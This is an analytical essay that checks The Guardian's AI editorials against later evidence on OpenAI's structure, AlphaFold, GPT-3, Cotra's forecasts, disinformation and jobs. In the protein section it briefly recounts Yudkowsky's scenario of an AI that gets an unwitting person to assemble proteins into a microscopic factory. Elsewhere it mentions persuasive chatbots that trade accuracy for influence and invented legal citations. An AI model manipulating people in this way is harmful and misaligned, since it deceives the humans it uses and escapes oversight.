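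In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that sells ordinary shares but must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The change removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, compared with Microsoft's 27%.

But the foundation kept more power than a minority shareholder normally has. It appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on questions of safety the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' profits. OpenAI had planned to end the non-profit's control but gave that up in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. These officials used ordinary charity and company law to keep the company under the non-profit's control,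 which the board had failed to do in 2023.

These powers are real, though the people who hold them may not want to use them. The two boards have nearly the same directors, and the last board to challenge Altman lost. The Guardian was therefore mostly right about how OpenAI makes money but too pessimistic about its legal structure.

In February 2026, the Guardian also said AI companies' revenues were not growing fast enough. OpenAI's third-quarter figures that year are mixed evidence of this. The Next Web reported in "OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen" (November 2026) that revenue had almost tripled in a year. But the adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, so OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar that came in. The Wall Street Journal then reported that annualised revenue, the latest sales projected over a full year, had stayed at about $50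 billion for two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

The Guardian was right if "fast enough" means fast enough to cover costs. This matters for regulation because a company losing this much money is under pressure to find new income quickly, whether from advertising in ChatGPT or from customers it once avoided.

### The Guardian's own interest

On 14 February 2025, The Guardian's parent, Guardian Media Group, and OpenAI announced a partnership that lets ChatGPT show extended summaries of Guardian journalism, with attribution and links (OpenAI, 2025). The newspaper would in turn adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, and use it to develop tools for readers and staff. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported that The Guardian would receive compensation. The announcement did not give the amount or mention using articles to train models.

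Press Gazette also noted that ChatGPT was already using Guardian journalism and did not always link to it. The day before the OpenAI announcement, The Guardian had joined other publishers in suing Cohere, a Canadian AI company, over unauthorised use of their work. But in 2024 it had made a deal with ProRata, whose technology is meant to credit publishers and share revenue with them, according to Engadget's *The Guardian is the latest news organization to partner with OpenAI*.

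The Guardian has a reason to be lenient towards OpenAI, which pays it, but it also wants AI companies to pay for articles and so gains from tougher copyright law. Its editorials after February 2025 show no obvious sign of leniency. They attacked Britain's dependence on American technology and called for strong state regulation.

The paper's financial interest in copyright is harder to separate from its opinions. In April 2023 The Guardian complained about programs that scraped creative work without acknowledgement or payment. In "Changes to copyright laws" (March 2026), it argued that the law should protect authors over big tech. The editorial described that week's London Book Fair, where books carried "Human Authored" stamps and visitors received copies of the anthology *Don't Steal This Book*. Novelists have a strong case, but a newspaper group that licenses its archive would benefit from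 the same rules.

Five days later the government said it needed more evidence before deciding. White (2026), in *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy*, took a fairly kind view of the delay, suggesting that ministers had begun to see how complicated the subject was. He objected to the media's habit of presenting it as a fight between big music and big tech. He worried that very strict copyright would hold back research, which also depends on computers analysing large amounts of text.

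Publishers got a quicker response from the competition regulator. Lewis (2026) reported in *Editorial*, a piece for the International Bar Association, that the Competition and Markets Authority had moved to protect publishers and the public from some of AI's most obviously harmful effects. As with Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023, an existing regulator acted while the argument over new legislation continued.

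## How have its claims about AI's abilities and effects held up?

The Guardian wanted AI regulated because of what it thought AI could do and was already doing to people. It made many claims about both but rarely gave dates and almost never gave probabilities, so the claims are easy to judge unfairly. Anyone can excuse a vague forecast by saying it needs more time, and a claim about AI that was accurate in 2023 can look foolish in 2026.

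Different claims therefore need different tests. The Guardian's own forecasts can be judged by whether they have come true yet. When the Guardian quotes someone else's forecast, it is responsible only for choosing a sensible forecaster and reporting the forecast accurately. Its statements about the present should be judged by what was true when they were published. None of these tests works for the 2018 claim that a godlike computer is impossible, because only building one could refute it.

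### Yudkowsky and the protein problem

Proteins are chains of chemical units called amino acids. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory is slow and expensive, so biologists had hoped since the 1970s to calculate it from the sequence of amino acids.

An early Guardian editorial on protein modelling, apparently from before 2018, suggested that Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the task would take a superintelligence. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known people to argue that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

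He had actually claimed that a superintelligence could solve protein folding, not that nothing less could. He had long used proteins as the first step of a scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes much cleverer than people. It solves the folding problem, emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and gets an unwitting person to mix them into the beginnings of a microscopic factory. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay of June 2022, he recalls critics asking how he knew that "even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem" without planet-sized computers. This is his own recollection, written after events had favoured him, but the older scenario is consistent with it. The scenario also requires something harder than predicting a protein's shape, because the AI has to design a new protein to do a particular job.

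In November 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 won CASP, a biennial contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories have found but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers regard roughly 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. No computer could try every possible shape, so DeepMind trained a neural network on the public archive of known structures. For each new protein, the program compares related sequences from many species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch once the protein has folded. Because AlphaFold2 can do nothing except predict protein shapes, its success refutes the view The Guardian attributed to Yudkowsky, but not the view he held.

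The Guardian's December 2020 editorial on this result said DeepMind had answered "one big scientific question", but that the folding problem was "far from being solved". Both can be true, because the problem has several parts. AlphaFold2 could predict the shape of a single protein chain but, as the editorial pointed out, not how several proteins fit together. Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain* adds that the program brought no sudden leap in understanding why proteins fold as they do. Still, "far from being solved" gave AlphaFold2 too little credit. The contest's organisers considered the central problem effectively solved, and Outeiral (2026) still ranks AlphaFold2 as this century's most significant advance in computational biology.

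The Guardian was more worried that DeepMind would sell the system instead of sharing it, so that universities would spend public money on a program built partly on publicly funded research. According to Kahn's *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks* (2021), DeepMind had promised some form of access when it announced its win, before the editorial appeared. It kept the promise in July 2021 by publishing its method, releasing the code and putting about 350,000 predicted structures in a free database. These covered almost every human protein, while experiments had determined the structures of only 17%. The geneticist Paul Nurse said the free release was appropriate because DeepMind had trained the program on public data, which was close to The Guardian's argument. DeepMind later extended its predictions to 214 million proteins. Prospect reported that DeepMind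 rated 35% of them highly accurate and another 45% good enough for many kinds of research.

The Guardian's fear was wrong about the system it was writing about but largely right about the next one, AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind described it in Nature in May 2024 without releasing the code. Scientists could use it only through a website, for non-commercial work and with a daily limit, and more than 1,000 of them signed a letter of protest. That November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use, but it gives the trained settings the code needs to make predictions only to academics who apply. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs uses the technology to develop drugs.

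### Learning from a few examples

In 2020 and again in 2021, The Guardian said that machines could not learn a task from a few examples, as people do. By 2021, at least, there was good evidence against this. In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", published in May 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 by giving it a prompt with worked examples, typically between 10 and 100, followed by a new question. They did this without retraining the model or changing its settings. With the examples, GPT-3 answered 71% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 64% without them, and it added two-digit numbers perfectly.

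The Guardian's claim is easier to defend if it refers to training. GPT-3 had processed hundreds of billions of words before anyone showed it those examples, far more than a person encounters in a lifetime. Brown and colleagues were unsure whether the model learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one it had already seen in training. Later evidence makes recognition less likely. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any presence online. Gemini then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The Guardian was right that machines need far more data than people to become capable, but wrong about what they can learn afterwards.

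### The year 2052

In 2021 The Guardian cited an estimate of 2052 by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra was estimating when a certain kind of training would become affordable, not when machines will match people. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises her method as asking what it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest tasks humans do, and when that will be cheap enough for somebody to try. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) gives a median of 2052, within a range from 2036 to 2100. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

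It is too early to judge Cotra's forecast of an even chance by 2052, but she soon moved her median, to about 2040 in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of the forecast, attributes most of the error to one input. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make computing power about 30% more productive each year, but the real figure was about 200%. She had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other. A later version of the model, with corrected figures for this input and for the growth of computing power, gives a date of about 2030.

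Cotra's shorter-range forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that this already felt much too conservative, because a model released in February had reached about 12 hours. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would become fully automated within the year.

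The Guardian had picked a serious forecaster in Cotra, and the error was hers. Still, a reader who remembered only the year would have thought her forecast more precise than she claimed.

### Mathematics and truth

In February 2023 The Guardian complained that ChatGPT "gets basic maths wrong" and criticised chatbots' truthfulness. Both criticisms were correct. GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, could do two-digit sums but got fewer than one in ten five-digit additions right, because it predicted likely text instead of calculating. Days before the editorial, OpenAI had announced an update to improve ChatGPT's mathematics and factual accuracy. The same month, Google's advertisement for its rival chatbot Bard included a false claim about the James Webb telescope.

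The complaint about mathematics was soon out of date. OpenAI trained o1, the model in Apollo's 2024 test, to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved 74% of the problems in a hard American school competition, compared with 12% for the company's previous model. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, and a computer has checked the proof.

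Chatbots have improved less at answering ordinary questions accurately. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting. NPR's "AI chatbots are becoming political advisers" (November 2026) reported that 14% of October's answers were wrong or out of date, including one in ten of ChatGPT's. Such systems can settle a major mathematical problem and still misstate a polling rule because a proof checker can reject every faulty step until the agents produce a sound one, whereas nobody checks a chatbot's answer before a voter reads it.

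The Guardian warned in April 2023 that AI's false claims "may end up in court", which had already happened. On 1 March two New York lawyers had filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in June a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. In 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the claimant's 45 citations were to nonexistent cases. The paper may instead have meant that people would sue over what chatbots said about them, which also happened. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in June 2023 but lost.

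### Disinformation as a weapon

The Guardian compared AI-driven disinformation to a "weapon of mass destruction" in 2020 and warned of an "explosion of disinformation" in April 2023. The 2023 warning was about quantity, and it proved right. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 49 largely AI-written sites in May 2023 and more than 1,200 two years later. The 2020 comparison implied enormous damage, which these counts don't measure.

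The 2024 elections were the obvious test. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, but no evidence that these had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI from elections that year and judged that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. But researchers can count only the fakes that somebody noticed, and changes in what millions of people casually believe are harder to detect than a viral video.

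Experiments on persuasion give more reason for concern. In a December 2025 study in Science, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with AI models. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In Nature the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters almost four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

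These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part and talked to a chatbot for several minutes, whereas voters at home can close the chat. So on the evidence so far, the comparison with a weapon of mass destruction was an exaggeration, and private conversations with chatbots now look more likely to cause the harm than a flood of fake articles.

### Who lost work first?

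In "Passing Go", The Guardian expected AI to "still further hollow out the middle classes", leaving an hourglass society of the very rich and the very poor. It also said companies were using machine learning "largely to replace unskilled labour", and gave the example of a robot concierge that IBM was testing in a Hilton hotel. It reasoned that employers simplify a job until a machine can do it, which the paper called "artificial stupidity".

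Unskilled workers in general were not hit first. The clearest evidence is about young people starting out in office jobs. In "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. When they first reported such a gap a year earlier, two of their main examples were customer service and software development, which takes years to learn. Cleaners and care workers, whom the 2016 argument would seem to put in danger, do physical work that a language model can't take over.

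Call centres fit the paper's theory better, since companies had scripted much of the work long before chatbots could follow a script. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in "After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking" (October 2026) that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. But the Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' "AI was supposed to kill this industry" (November 2026).

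The 2016 editorial also expressed concern that doctors were losing their skill at diagnosis as AI took on some of the work. A 2025 study of Polish endoscopists gives this some support. After their clinics introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel, the doctors' detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28% to 22%. The study compared periods before and after the change, without randomisation, so something else may have contributed to the fall.

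The "vast job losses" that The Guardian listed among AI's risks in April 2023 have not happened. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). The Banque de France's "Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people" (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

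By September 2025 The Guardian was describing something much closer to this pattern, writing that AI "already appears to be squeezing" entry-level white-collar jobs. The same editorial defended the Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century. Following the historian E. P. Thompson, it argued that they had opposed an economic system that ignored what the machines did to their lives, rather than blindly resisting machinery. It added that the new datacentres would create little work.

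The Guardian's sentence about entry-level jobs has held up well, and it was right to hedge with "appears". In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a weak market for young workers may explain part of the gap elsewhere.

The evidence on inequality is mixed. The economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimate that rapid wage growth at the bottom of the American labour market after the pandemic undid about a third of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. That is the opposite of the hourglass the 2016 editorial expected, though it had more to do with a shortage of workers than with AI. The editorial also expected the gains to go to the firms that paid for the technology. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of America's gross domestic income. According to the International Business Times' "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest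 Share of America's Growing Economy" (December 2026), this puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. It is unclear how much of that is due to AI.

| Claim | Date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will hollow out the middle classes | March 2016 | Young office workers lost ground; low American wages rose; labour's share of income fell | Unsettled |
| Machine learning mainly replaces unskilled labour | March 2016 | The clearest effects are on entry-level office work | Mostly wrong |
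| Yudkowsky thought protein prediction needed a superintelligence | Apparently before 2018 | He said a superintelligence could do it, not that only one could | Misreported |
| DeepMind may not share AlphaFold2 | December 2020 | Free release in 2021; restrictions on AlphaFold 3 in 2024 | Wrong, then largely right about its successor |
| Machines can't learn from a few examples | 2020 and 2021 | GPT-3 did so from its prompt | Wrong, except about training |
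| Disinformation is like a weapon of mass destruction | 2020 | No known effect on the 2024 results studied; chatbots persuade in experiments | Exaggerated so far |
| Cotra's estimate of 2052 | 2021 | Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022 | A quoted forecast, now out of date |
| ChatGPT "gets basic maths wrong" | February 2023 | AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 | Right then, not now |
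| AI's false claims may end up in court | April 2023 | Lawyers had already filed invented cases | Right |
| AI risks "vast job losses" | April 2023 | No widespread displacement by 2026 | Not so far |
| AI appears to be squeezing entry-level office jobs | September 2025 | A 19% employment gap for young Americans in exposed jobs | Probably right |
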